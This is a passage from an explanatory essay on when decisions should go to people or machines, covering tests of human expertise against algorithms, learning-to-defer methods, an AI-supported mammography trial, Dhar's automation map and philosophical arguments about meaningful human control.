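Schechtman and colleagues count an adviser's choice to help a student as expert only if the help improves the student's result, the adviser offers it because of something the algorithm doesn't know, and it helps this student more than it would help others. In a case based on a real one, an adviser learned that a student's medical condition made it hard to walk far, so planned a timetable with classrooms close together.

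They prove that nobody can establish all this from records of inputs, actions and outcomes alone. Suppose that among students with identical records, 80% of those who get help with a degree plan earn high grades, compared with 60% of the rest. Perhaps the advisers picked students at random and a plan helps everyone. Perhaps plans are useless and the advisers gave them to students who were already keen. Or perhaps the advisers could tell who would benefit. All three explanations fit the figures, and in each case swapping the advisers' decisions would make them match the grades less well.

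Good advice can look harmful because advisers may concentrate on students in trouble, who then do worse than their classmates despite the help. Schechtman's team therefore tested 20 kinds of action for links to either better or worse outcomes. Five were linked to grades or to returning the next term. Students did better if advisers had worked on a degree plan with them or recommended a timetable. They did worse if advisers had told them to correct their timetable, asked them to book an appointment or raised problems with their progress.

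These five kinds, which the researchers describe as potentially expert, made up 67% of all actions. That figure is generous, because it counts every action of a given kind once the kind as a whole passes the test. The advisers' notes suggest that they used facts the software lacked, such as money worries and career plans. However, the researchers matched students mainly on facts from when they enrolled. An adviser who warned a student about poor progress may have seen recent grades, which an algorithm could also use. Schechtman and colleagues add that students who ask for a timetable are probably planning to return anyway.

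A further trial could separate these explanations. Advisers would choose which students to help in one group, and a lottery would choose the same number in another. If the first group did better overall, that would show the advisers could tell who would benefit.

### Groups that no model can tell apart

Matching breaks down completely for images, since no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical pairs with groups of cases that "look the same" to every model in a chosen class. The class might be a handful of existing models or every possible model of a certain type. A group *S* is indistinguishable if, for every model *f* in the class,

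|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ α,

where α is now a small number that sets how strict the definition is. Covariance measures whether two things tend to rise and fall together. When both are yes-or-no, it is the share of cases in which both are yes, minus the share we would expect if they were unrelated. The definition therefore requires that, within the group, no model's answers have more than a negligible connection with the outcomes. The models may still be very good at deciding which group a case belongs in.

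Suppose a group contains 100 X-rays, 40 of which show a disease. A model flags 50, and 20 of those show the disease. If its flags were unrelated to the disease, we would expect 50% × 40% = 20% of the X-rays to be flagged and show the disease. The actual share is also 20%, so the covariance between its flags and the disease is zero. A radiologist also flags 50, but 30 of those show the disease. Her covariance is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so she can partly separate cases that the model can't.

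The 2024 paper proves that a simple rule based on the person's answer, fitted separately within each group, will beat every model in the class. Its average squared error is lower by at least

4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2α.

In the example, a model that can't separate the X-rays can do no better than give each a 40% chance of disease, for an error of 0.24. Giving 60% to those the radiologist flagged and 20% to the others reduces the error to 0.20. The gain of 0.04 is exactly 4 × 0.10². If the radiologist's answers were unrelated to the outcomes in some group, the rule would not use them there.

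### The X-rays that eight models called positive

The researchers tried this on eight leading models from a public competition to read chest X-rays. They used 500 X-rays to compare the models with three radiologists at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Five other radiologists decided by majority vote which patients had it. Overall, the three radiologists and the models did about equally well.

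The researchers grouped X-rays that had received similar yes-or-no answers from the eight models. In one group of 148 X-rays, all eight models answered yes every time. Because their answers never varied within this group, they couldn't separate patients who had the condition from those who didn't, and their covariance with the outcome was zero. The radiologists' published success rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 didn't, so one can work out the counts.

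| | Correctly cleared, of 42 | Missed, of 106 | Right, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every model in this group, using a measure of correlation on which the models score zero. But giving these cases to the first or third radiologist would have produced only one more right answer, and giving them to the second would have produced nine fewer.

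The radiologists' answers still contain information. Across the group, 72% of patients had the condition, compared with 49% of those the first radiologist cleared. That difference matters for a forecast, but a patient she clears is still almost as likely to have the condition as not. If a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital should go on treating these patients as positive whatever she says. Her answer would be more useful for deciding which patients to rescan first.

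A hospital can identify this group before anyone knows the right answers, by checking whether all eight models gave a positive result. In this group, the models' agreement is not a good reason to leave a radiologist out. The 2024 paper found similar groups for two other conditions, in which at least two of the three radiologists did better than the models on the same measure. For another two conditions, there were too few data to be sure.

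The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information, and a newer model may well notice whatever they noticed. Another weakness is that the answers treated as correct came from other radiologists. If radiologists share a habit that has nothing to do with the disease, that habit would look like knowledge in this test.

Alur and colleagues also tested people against a far larger class of models. People looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. The models used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling. The researchers built an algorithm designed so that no small decision tree using those features could improve on it much, and grouped the photographs by its scores. The algorithm was right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best group of people. Yet people's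 guesses were related to the results within every group of photographs, which suggests that they added something no small decision tree could get from those features. A more complex model might have been able to get it from the same features.

### How much people could add

A test can show that people have something to add even if it is too little to be worth their time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure the amount. For a person who might add to a machine, they calculate

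value added = *R*(machine and person) − *R*(machine),

where *R* is the best average score anyone could get by making ideal use of that information. To estimate it, they train one model to predict outcomes from the machine's answers alone and another to predict them from both sets of answers, then compare the scores. The person's contribution can be free text, such as a radiologist's report.

They applied this to chest X-rays and used two blood tests as the outcome, which avoids judging radiologists by the opinions of other radiologists. The radiologists' reports added information to all five image models tested, and each model added information to the reports.

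Because *R* assumes ideal use, the value added is the most a hospital could gain. Guo and colleagues also looked at an experiment in which people tried to spot fake videos, and real decisions there fell well short of the maximum. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value of all the information the researchers could measure, and people's unaided judgements captured about 15%. When people saw the AI's prediction before giving a final answer, their answers captured only about 30%, so much of what the AI had detected was lost.

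## Who should decide which cases go to a person?

Even if a doctor has knowledge that a machine lacks, someone or something has to decide which cases go to her. The doctor can decide case by case whether to rely on the machine. The machine can handle the cases where its confidence is high and refer the rest to her. Or the hospital can set a rule in advance, for example that two doctors read every scan above a certain risk score. The bail judges, hiring managers and sales planners all chose for themselves when to follow the machine, and most of them chose badly.

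### Passing photographs back and forth

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) tested people and an AI on the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. Each photograph had to be matched to one of ten categories, such as ten breeds of dog. Some people worked alone. Others could hand a photograph to the AI, whose answer then counted as theirs and earned them the same pay. In another arrangement, the AI handed a photograph to a person whenever it estimated its own chance of being right at below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

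| Arrangement | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who could pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which could pass photographs to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect division, judged with hindsight | 89.9% |

When people could delegate to the AI, they improved slightly, but the gain could be due to chance and they still did worse than the AI. When the AI delegated to people, it gained ten points, even though those people were worse at the task than it was. Only three of the 146 people paired with the AI made the result worse than what it achieved alone.

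Distrust of the AI doesn't explain why people delegated so badly. In a second experiment, 453 new participants also rated how certain they were about each photograph. Fügener's team advised one group to pass any photograph they weren't fully certain about to the AI, and for another group the software passed these on automatically. The share of photographs that went to the AI rose from 13% to about 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule. Neither was better than leaving everything to the AI.

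People misjudged which photographs were hard for them. On photographs that at least 70% of people got right, their certainty tracked the actual difficulty. On harder ones, their certainty was almost unrelated to difficulty, so they kept many photographs that they then got wrong. In a 2021 test, showing them the correct answer after every photograph didn't help. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (2019) reports the same finding from an earlier experiment by the team.

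The AI, by contrast, estimated its own accuracy well. Its scores implied that it would get about 77 of the 100 photographs right, and it got 77. This result is less impressive because the photographs came from the collection on which it had trained. When the researchers lowered the photographs' resolution, the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people scored 48%. Even then, almost any threshold for passing photographs to a person gave higher accuracy than the AI or people alone, and the best threshold reached about 63%.

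The helpers in these experiments classified all 100 photographs, and the researchers later counted their answers only for the ones the AI would have passed to a person. No one worked only on photographs that were difficult for the AI, and people may behave differently when every case they see is a hard one.

### The deferral rule

The AI's threshold took no account of how good people were at a particular photograph. A better rule for deferral, in which a system passes some cases to a person and decides the rest itself, compares the two on each case. Let *m* be the machine's chance of error and *p* the person's, *L* the cost of an error and *t* the cost of the person's time. The system should pass the case on when

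*pL* + *t* < *mL*,

which means when *m* − *p* is more than *t*/*L*. Suppose an error in reading an X-ray costs £1,000 on average and a radiologist's time costs £20 per image.

| X-ray | Machine's chance of error | Radiologist's chance of error | Cost if the machine decides | Cost if the radiologist decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 1% | 0.5% | £10 | £5 + £20 = £25 | Machine |
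| Blurred image | 40% | 39% | £400 | £390 + £20 = £410 | Machine |
| Unusual implant | 10% | 2% | £100 | £20 + £20 = £40 | Radiologist |

The radiologist is more accurate on all three, but only the X-ray with the implant is worth sending to her. A system that referred the cases with the lowest confidence would send her the blurred image, wasting £10, and keep the one with the implant, where she would have saved £60. Low confidence indicates that the machine may be wrong, but doesn't show whether a person would be right. The simple threshold did well on the photographs because people could recognise many of those that were difficult for the AI, but the same may not be true of X-rays.

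### Learning to defer

Nobody knows *m* and *p* for a new case, so researchers train systems to estimate both, a method called learning to defer. Training requires records of past cases that include the machine's inputs, the right answer and the expert's answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a common version. A network that checks for a disease has three outputs, "yes", "no" and "ask". On each past case, training strengthens the output for the right answer, and it strengthens "ask" only if the expert got that case right. On a new case, the system follows the strongest output. It ends up referring the kinds of case that it can't diagnose reliably but the expert usually can. This version doesn't account for the expert's time, but a designer can add a penalty for using it.

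*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a system can sort cases only by the information it has. If 1,000 patients have identical records, and 50 of them have a visible sign that the records leave out, the system cannot separate those 50 from the rest using the records alone.

| | Patients | Machine right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
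| With the sign | 50 | 10 | 48 |
| Without the sign | 950 | 893 | 808 |
| All | 1,000 | 903 | 856 |

The system can't tell the 1,000 patients apart, so it must either keep them all or pass them all to a doctor, and it gets more decisions right by keeping them. Passing on only the 50 would give 48 + 893 = 941 right decisions, 38 more than keeping everyone. More training data of the same kind won't recover those 38. A machine therefore can't be relied on to pass on a case with a broken leg, and a doctor who sees one must be able to step in without being asked.

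Even without hidden facts, the method partly defeats its own purpose. The more varied a person's strengths are, the more precisely the system has to model them to send her the right cases. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a system that can do this may have learned so much of what she knows that her help is no longer needed.

### No free lunch

A hospital without such data might simply follow whichever reports higher confidence, the doctor or the machine. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can go badly wrong even if both are calibrated, meaning that of all the patients to whom the doctor gives an 80% chance of disease, 80% have it, and the same holds for the machine.

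Their theorem concerns fixed rules that turn the two probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following the more confident party. Unless such a rule in effect always follows the same party, it will do worse in some situations than the less accurate party alone.

A small invented example shows how it happens.

| Patients | Doctor's probability | Machine's probability | Actually ill | Doctor right | Machine right | More confident party right |
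|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 10 | 80% | 30% | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 30% | 80% | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 | | | 43 | 47 | 47 | 43 |

The doctor gives 50 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 40 of them are, so she is calibrated. The machine is calibrated too. An answer of 80% is more confident than one of 30%, which amounts to 70% confidence that the patient is well. But when the two disagree, whichever gives the 80% answer is right only three times in ten. Following the more confident answer gives 43 right answers, fewer than the doctor or the machine gets alone.

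Someone with records of both parties' answers to the same cases would see that most of the 20 patients they disagree about are healthy. Calling all 20 healthy gives 37 + 7 + 7 = 51 right answers, more than either party gets alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that guarantees require either such joint records or some assurance that the two parties' errors are independent. Usually, nobody can give that assurance for a person and a machine looking at the same case.

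The theorem shows that good confidence estimates from both the person and the AI aren't enough to know beforehand that a rule is safe. It doesn't mean that simple rules will usually fail. The AI's threshold for photographs was a simple rule, and it worked.

It leaves one exception. A calibrated party that is completely certain is never wrong, so the other can always give way, but 95% confidence would not be enough for this guarantee. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other overrule only obvious mistakes. This is close to Meehl's position on the broken leg and has the same weakness in practice, because people who feel certain are often wrong. A sensible division is for the machine or a fixed rule to select most of the cases that people see, and for people to step in uninvited only when they can point to something as obvious as a broken leg.

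### One radiologist or two

The best test of a fixed rule comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Live Science, *'A second set of eyes'*).

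The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. In the table, the count of readings comes from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues' analysis of the same trial, and the number of cancers found comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
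|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with no more false alarms. The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show only that the new arrangement would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and their margin of error rules out an increase of more than 18%.

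The rule saves time because a second reading is worth much less when the risk is low. Most examinations seem to have gone to a single reader; *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share at about 90%. But the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work this way and how much from the marks on the images, which would probably have helped even if two radiologists had still read everything. The AI also never cleared a woman by itself, so the trial supports letting a machine decide which cases get a second reader, which is a smaller step than letting it decide which cases get a reader at all.

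### A machine that is sure and wrong

A rule based on a risk score fails when the machine gives a low score to someone who is ill. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked back at 1,254 breast cancers and found that an AI had given 80% of them the highest score, 10, but 26 the lowest score, 1. Radiologists hadn't done much better with those 26, finding only three at screening. The other 23 were diagnosed later as interval cancers.

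A second radiologist might make a difference for another group of cancers. Of the 949 that screening had found, 69 scored below 10, so the Swedish rule would have given them a single reader. In 21 of the 69, only one of the two Norwegian radiologists had flagged the mammogram. If one of the two had been picked at random to read each mammogram, about ten of these cancers would have gone unflagged, or roughly 1% of those that screening found. This estimate is rough, because the AI's marks might have alerted the remaining reader. It is also small compared with the number of extra cancers found in Sweden.

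Confidence is a worse guide when the world has changed since training. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) works out when a system becomes more accurate by acting only on cases above a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold always helps if and only if no band of confidence has higher accuracy than the average for all cases above it. Doku finds that this condition mostly holds when confidence is low because the system lacks data. For example, a film recommender that measures confidence by the number of ratings it has from a user rightly assigns low confidence to its predictions for a new user.

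But someone who has rated 1,000 films may have changed her tastes, and then the recommender gives high confidence to outdated predictions. When Doku tested such a system on ratings made after the ones it had learned from, raising the threshold reduced accuracy as often as leaving out cases at random did. Measures that allowed for how recent the ratings were, or for disagreement among several models, did better but didn't remove the problem.

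Doku also tried the more direct approach of training a model to recognise exceptions, meaning cases where earlier predictions had been far off. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the model scored about 0.71 on the data it learned from and about 0.62 on new data. Past exceptions were only a weak guide to later ones. His fallback was usually a default ranking instead of a person, but a hospital that trained a model on its machine's old mistakes could have the same problem.

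### Tired experts and long queues

The person's side of the rule changes too, sometimes within a few hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In the X-ray example, if tiredness raised the radiologist's chance of error on the implant from 2% to 9%, her side of the comparison would rise to £90 + £20 = £110. The case should then stay with the machine, because its side is only £100.

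Mou's team built a system that allows for this by learning how an expert's accuracy changes over a session and tracking whether her recent answers were right. They tested it on the recorded answers of three people whose accuracy had drifted while they labelled images. It beat a system that assumed constant accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be chance. It also did better on chest X-rays, but with simulated radiologists whose tiredness the researchers had exaggerated to make the methods easier to compare.

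Such a system learns about the expert only from the cases it sends her. If it stops sending her cases because she is tired, it may not detect that she has recovered. An employer could also use its records to monitor each worker's mistakes, and Mou and colleagues want the records used only to decide who gets which case.

Limited staff add a cost that the basic rule leaves out, because every case that goes to a busy expert delays the others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that a system should pass a case on only when the machine's expected error cost is more than the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting. Suppose a radiologist finishes one image every ten minutes, each waiting image costs £5 for every ten minutes, and no more arrive. Clearing a queue of *b* images then costs

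5 × *b*(*b* + 1)/2

pounds, so adding the *b*th image costs an extra 5*b*. If the X-ray with the implant would be the 14th in the queue, it adds £70 of waiting. Passing it on would cost £20 + £20 + £70 = £110, and again the machine should keep it. When Waymo's cars flooded its staff with requests during the San Francisco power cut, a rule of this kind would have let the cars settle more of the easier junctions alone.

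Saketos and colleagues also deal with a version of the selective-labels problem. If the system accepts the machine's answer, nobody checks it, so the system learns how far to trust the machine only from the cases it passes to experts. A few lucky results at one level of confidence could make it stop checking that level for good. Their method avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it consults experts more often at first. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when the experts couldn't keep up and none when they could. But the model assumes that experts are always right, so it doesn't account for the mistakes of a tired radiologist.

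### A pile of unusual cases

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tried three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods could send 10% of all the images to an expert, they sent between 38% and 48% of those with the condition. That may be a good use of the expert, since rare conditions are hard for a machine to learn. But her error rate was probably measured on a more ordinary mix, so it may not apply to the cases she is sent.

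The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half the pictures, but only 62% when they made up nine-tenths. Pesenti's team suspect that people who have given the same answer many times in a row begin to doubt it, because they expect a more even mix. The team suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven, but haven't tested whether this works.

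Radiologists may read mammograms differently when more of the cases are cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence* compares readings of the same 758 mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and in a later study, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women in screening, but found 81% and cleared only 67% in the study. They may have changed partly because they knew that no patient depended on their answers in the study. Still, someone predicting their errors from the screening figures would have expected six false alarms among the 379 healthy women, and there were 124.

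A hospital can reduce several of these problems by also sending people a small random sample of the cases the machine would have kept. The sample makes the mix of cases people see less lopsided, shows whether a tired expert has recovered, and provides records of people's and the machine's answers to the same cases. It is much worse at finding rare mistakes, because a small random sample will usually contain none.

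## Which kinds of decision should be kept from a machine, wholly or in part?

Choosing who should judge each case takes time, staff and records that many organisations don't have. They can instead assign a whole kind of decision in advance to a machine, a person or both. For example, email providers let software decide what counts as spam, while courts leave sentencing to judges.

### Dhar's map of decisions

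Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor who has built automated trading systems, suggested a way to sort such decisions in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (2016). He plots each decision on two axes. The horizontal axis is predictability, meaning how much better than chance the best current systems perform, and the vertical axis is the harm an error would do, financial or otherwise. An upward-sloping line, the "automation frontier", separates decisions that suit machines, below it, from those that should stay with people, above it. The more harm an error would do, the more predictable a decision must be before Dhar would automate it.

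| Decision | Predictability in 2016 | Cost of an error | Who should decide, in Dhar's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Slightly better than chance | Low | Machine |
| Spam filtering | Fairly high, with many mistakes | Low | Machine |
| Predicting diabetes | Too many false alarms and missed cases | High | Doctor, with a machine's help |
| Driving | Very high | Very high | Person, until cars improve and the law limits liability |

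One way to choose is to set a maximum acceptable average loss per decision, *K*. A machine with error rate *e* can then make decisions in which an error costs no more than *K*/*e*. If *K* is £1, that limit is £10 for a machine that errs in 10% of cases and £1,000 for one that errs in 0.1%.

High-frequency trading shows that a machine can be useful even if it is wrong almost half the time. Dhar told the Wall Street Journal's Gerry Baker that his trading algorithms are right in 50% to 54% of cases, which is enough to profit because they make many small bets. Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 unrelated bets of £1 each day and wins 51% of them on average. Ignoring fees, it gains an average of £200 a day and loses money on about one day in 44.

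Decisions move on the map as technology and law change. According to Acronym's *BTS*, Dhar's 2025 book, *Thinking with Machines*, turns the map into a "trust heatmap" with the same two axes. His views on where particular decisions belong have changed more than the axes. In 2016 he put long-term investing at the random end of the map, where people typically do no better than chance. In *DBOT*, Dhar and Sedoc (2025) now consider long-term investing feasible to automate. They explain that it had stayed with people because nobody had an exact theory to program or enough examples for a machine to learn from.

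Dhar and Sedoc's system imitates Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor who has published thousands of company valuations. An ordinary chatbot was too inconsistent for the job. It advised against buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, then reversed its advice minutes later when they reworded the question. So they divided the work among several specialised programs, one of which calculates a company's value from its accounts. The system does not yet match Damodaran, but it suggests that a decision can become easier to automate even if the future remains just as hard to predict.

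Driving has moved too. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At least where they operate, this contradicts *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), which uses Dhar's map to argue that even modest inaccuracies make full automation of driving impractical. Dhar now thinks 2025 may come to look like a turning point for driverless cars.

The map's main weakness is that neither axis describes the person who would otherwise decide. High stakes are a reason to choose whichever of person and machine would do less harm, by making fewer errors or less harmful ones, and that may be the machine. Dhar told Baker that he would trust an algorithm with his money but hesitates to trust one with his health, because a missed cancer does so much harm. It does the patient just as much harm when a doctor misses it.

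Predictability also depends on what counts as one decision. Dhar puts the accuracy of driverless cars at 99.999999%. If a car makes ten decisions a second, it would still make an error about every 116 days of continuous driving, and we can't tell from the figure whether that error would be a clumsy lane change or a fatal crash.

### A machine that errs less often but costs more

Suppose a machine errs in 1% of cases and a person in 3%. One in 50 of the machine's errors is a disaster, compared with one in 1,000 of the person's. A disaster does 10,000 times as much harm as any other error.

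| In a million cases | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 9,800 | 29,970 |
| Disasters | 200 | 30 |
| Total cost | 2,009,800 | 329,970 |
| Average cost per case | 2.01 | 0.33 |

The machine makes a third as many errors and costs about six times as much. In general, if *e* is the error rate, *s* the share of errors that are disasters and *D* the cost of a disaster, the average cost per case is

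*e* × [*sD* + (1 − *s*)].

If the other numbers stay the same, the person is the better choice whenever a disaster is more than about 119 times as bad as an ordinary error. People could disagree widely about how bad a disaster would be and still agree on who should decide.

Choosing between the machine and the person would require a much better estimate of how often disasters happen. The machine does less harm overall than the person only if it causes fewer than about 32 disasters in a million cases. Its true rate is 200 in a million, but a trial of 1,000 cases would still have an 82% chance of including no disasters. In such a trial, the machine would typically make about 10 ordinary errors and the person about 30, so the machine would look three times better.

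Enlarging a trial reduces uncertainty about the disaster rate only slowly. By a standard rule, if *n* cases pass without a disaster, the true rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the machine causes fewer than 32 disasters per million cases would therefore take about 94,000 cases without a disaster. Even that may not be enough if disasters come mostly from "edge cases" that the machine has not encountered. Dhar thinks the uncertainty about these cases is a reason to prefer human common sense.

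A machine's errors are not necessarily worse than a person's. Waymo's cars seem to have reduced the most serious crashes by a larger percentage than less serious ones, but the company had millions of miles of driving to judge from. A hospital buying a new diagnostic system will usually have much less evidence.

A cap on the stakes of each decision can limit the damage from any one error. If a cap cut the harm done by a disaster from 10,000 to 100, the machine's average harm would fall to 0.030 and the person's to 0.033. The machine would then do slightly less harm on average, even though it caused as many disasters as before. A trading firm can set such a cap by limiting the size of each trade, but nobody can cap the harm from a missed heart attack.

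### Undoing mistakes and repeating them

People can also limit the damage by letting the machine take only steps they can reverse. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) observe that AI agents now delete databases, advise patients and write legal documents, and that nobody can simply take back a wrong output. A company could allow an agent to move files to an archive but require a person to delete them. A bank's software could hold a suspicious payment for an hour while an employee decides whether to close the account.

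A reversible mistake does lasting harm if nobody notices it. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions a day and a fault makes 2% of them wrong. If people notice within a day, 20 decisions need correcting, but after 90 days there will be 1,800. Someone whose spam filter hides an important email will probably find out and complain. If software misreads a job applicant's form and rejects her, neither she nor the employer may ever know. Decisions that soon produce a visible result are therefore the most suitable for a machine, unless someone regularly checks a sample of the others.

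Copies of a machine also share its faults. Suppose 100 hospitals each face a 1% chance every year that their diagnostic system will fail badly. If they use unrelated systems, an average of one fails each year, and its neighbours can take its patients. If they all use the same software, all 100 fail together about once a century. The average is still one failure a year, but if the harm grows with the square of the number that fail at once, the average yearly harm is about 50 times greater with shared software.

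People also share mistakes, such as when medical schools teach a whole generation an outdated treatment, but they rarely copy each other exactly. Hospitals could reduce the risk of shared machine errors by trying each new version of a machine in a few places before the rest adopt it.

A second machine may be a weaker check than it seems. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) argues that several automated evaluators with related errors provide much less independent evidence than one would expect from their number. An independent check may require different evidence, different methods or a human expert.

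An expert can check a machine only if she has time to judge. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that an overseer may be ineffective when a system works far beyond human pace and scale. If software makes 10,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing them all would take about 63 people working eight-hour days. Five people would have about 14 seconds for each decision. In high-frequency trading, people can set limits beforehand and switch the system off, but they can't usefully approve each trade.

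Urgency can also be a reason to take a decision away from a person. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the literature, cites an argument that doctors may have to give up control to robots in some emergencies for the patient's sake. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) would instead give people the final decision in every high-risk operation, including those of surgical robots, and let AI only assist. Because that rule considers only how dangerous a decision is, it would keep a person in charge even where she reacts more slowly than the machine and does more harm.

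It is also usually better to divide a job into separate tasks and choose who does each than to give a person whatever a machine fails to finish. A machine might measure every tumour on a scan, for instance, while a doctor discusses with the patient whether to operate. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) argues that tools that are built to automate a task completely but fall short also make bad collaborators, because they interfere with the expert's own work.

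### Decisions that people owe each other

Some philosophers argue that certain decisions should stay with people even if a machine would make them more accurately, whereas arguments about cost give a person a role only if she improves the result. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, identifies five common purposes behind calls for human control and argues that the right form of control depends on the purpose. A person who is there for safety needs to catch mistakes, but one who is there to treat someone with dignity may be worth having even if she never catches any.

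One argument for keeping a decision with people is that someone can then be held responsible for it. When an ordinary machine does harm, we can usually trace the fault to its designer or owner. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes the philosopher Andreas Matthias's worry that we can't do this for machines that learn, because nobody programmed the behaviour that caused the harm. There may be no one to explain the decision, take the blame or pay damages. An insurance fund could pay the damages, but it could not give the victim an honest account of why someone chose to harm her.

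Adding a person to the process does not necessarily fill this gap. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against "moral crumple zones", in which people without meaningful control take the blame for a system's failures. The reviewer with 14 seconds for each decision is in this position. If she is there to take responsibility, she needs enough time, information and authority to overrule the machine.

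Another argument concerns what we owe the person affected. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka considers a defendant who receives a life sentence and a patient whose insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment. She argues that each deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for a human life and communicates it to them, even if human experts agree that the machine's answer was right. She adds that judges and doctors who hand over such decisions diminish themselves, because they stop using their moral abilities.

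Her argument covers only decisions where there is an existing relationship, such as that between a doctor and the patient she has a duty to. She sets aside driverless cars and weapons, where people often have no time to take back control. The argument also requires the person deciding to show regard for the life affected, rather than just sign off, and a judge can hardly show much in a bail hearing of less than five minutes.

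According to Delta, the newspaper of Delft University of Technology, the philosopher Scott Robbins thinks people should not delegate to AI decisions that need an explanation, such as one that may lead someone to ask "why are you accusing me of fraud". An accused person needs reasons she can dispute, and a machine's good average record doesn't give her any.

Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, proposes limiting machines to descriptions and leaving evaluative judgements to people. Software analysing a photograph could report that it shows a man with a black bag, which is a description. Calling him "suspicious" would both describe and condemn him, while calling him "bad" would only condemn him. Under this proposal, a camera system could report that a man is alone and loitering, but a person would have to decide whether he is suspicious and take responsibility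 for calling him that.

Robbins gives four reasons not to let machines make evaluations in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025). Nobody can measure how well machines evaluate, machines lack the moral agency to do it, and letting them do it could change our values. We also judge an evaluation by the reasons for it, which he thinks current AI cannot provide.

If there are no facts against which to check a machine's judgement of suspicious behaviour, we can't show that a police officer judges it better. Language models can now give reasons for their judgements, but plausible reasons may not be what produced the answer, and the same is true of the reasons people give. Descriptions also involve values, because somebody decided that the camera should look for loitering rather than littering.

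It is still useful to separate the forecast in a decision from the value judgement. If a machine forecasts that a prisoner has a 30% chance of being arrested again within two years of release, we can later check how often people given that forecast were arrested. Whether 30% is too high for release depends on how much we value the prisoner's freedom and other people's safety. A machine may be much better than a person at the forecast, but it has no special authority on that value judgement.

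Even so, the forecast can gradually take over the decision. Scores favour facts that are easy to count, so a parole board that relies on a score may stop considering a prisoner's remorse or how he has changed. The board would then be answering a narrower question than before, and even accurate forecasts could serve the wrong goal.

### Danaher's case for handing over tragic choices

Danaher accepts that giving a decision to a machine may leave nobody responsible, but argues that this is sometimes good for tragic choices, in which two moral duties conflict and neither clearly outweighs the other. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two dying patients, aged 80 and 50. Whichever she chooses, she will feel that she has failed the other.

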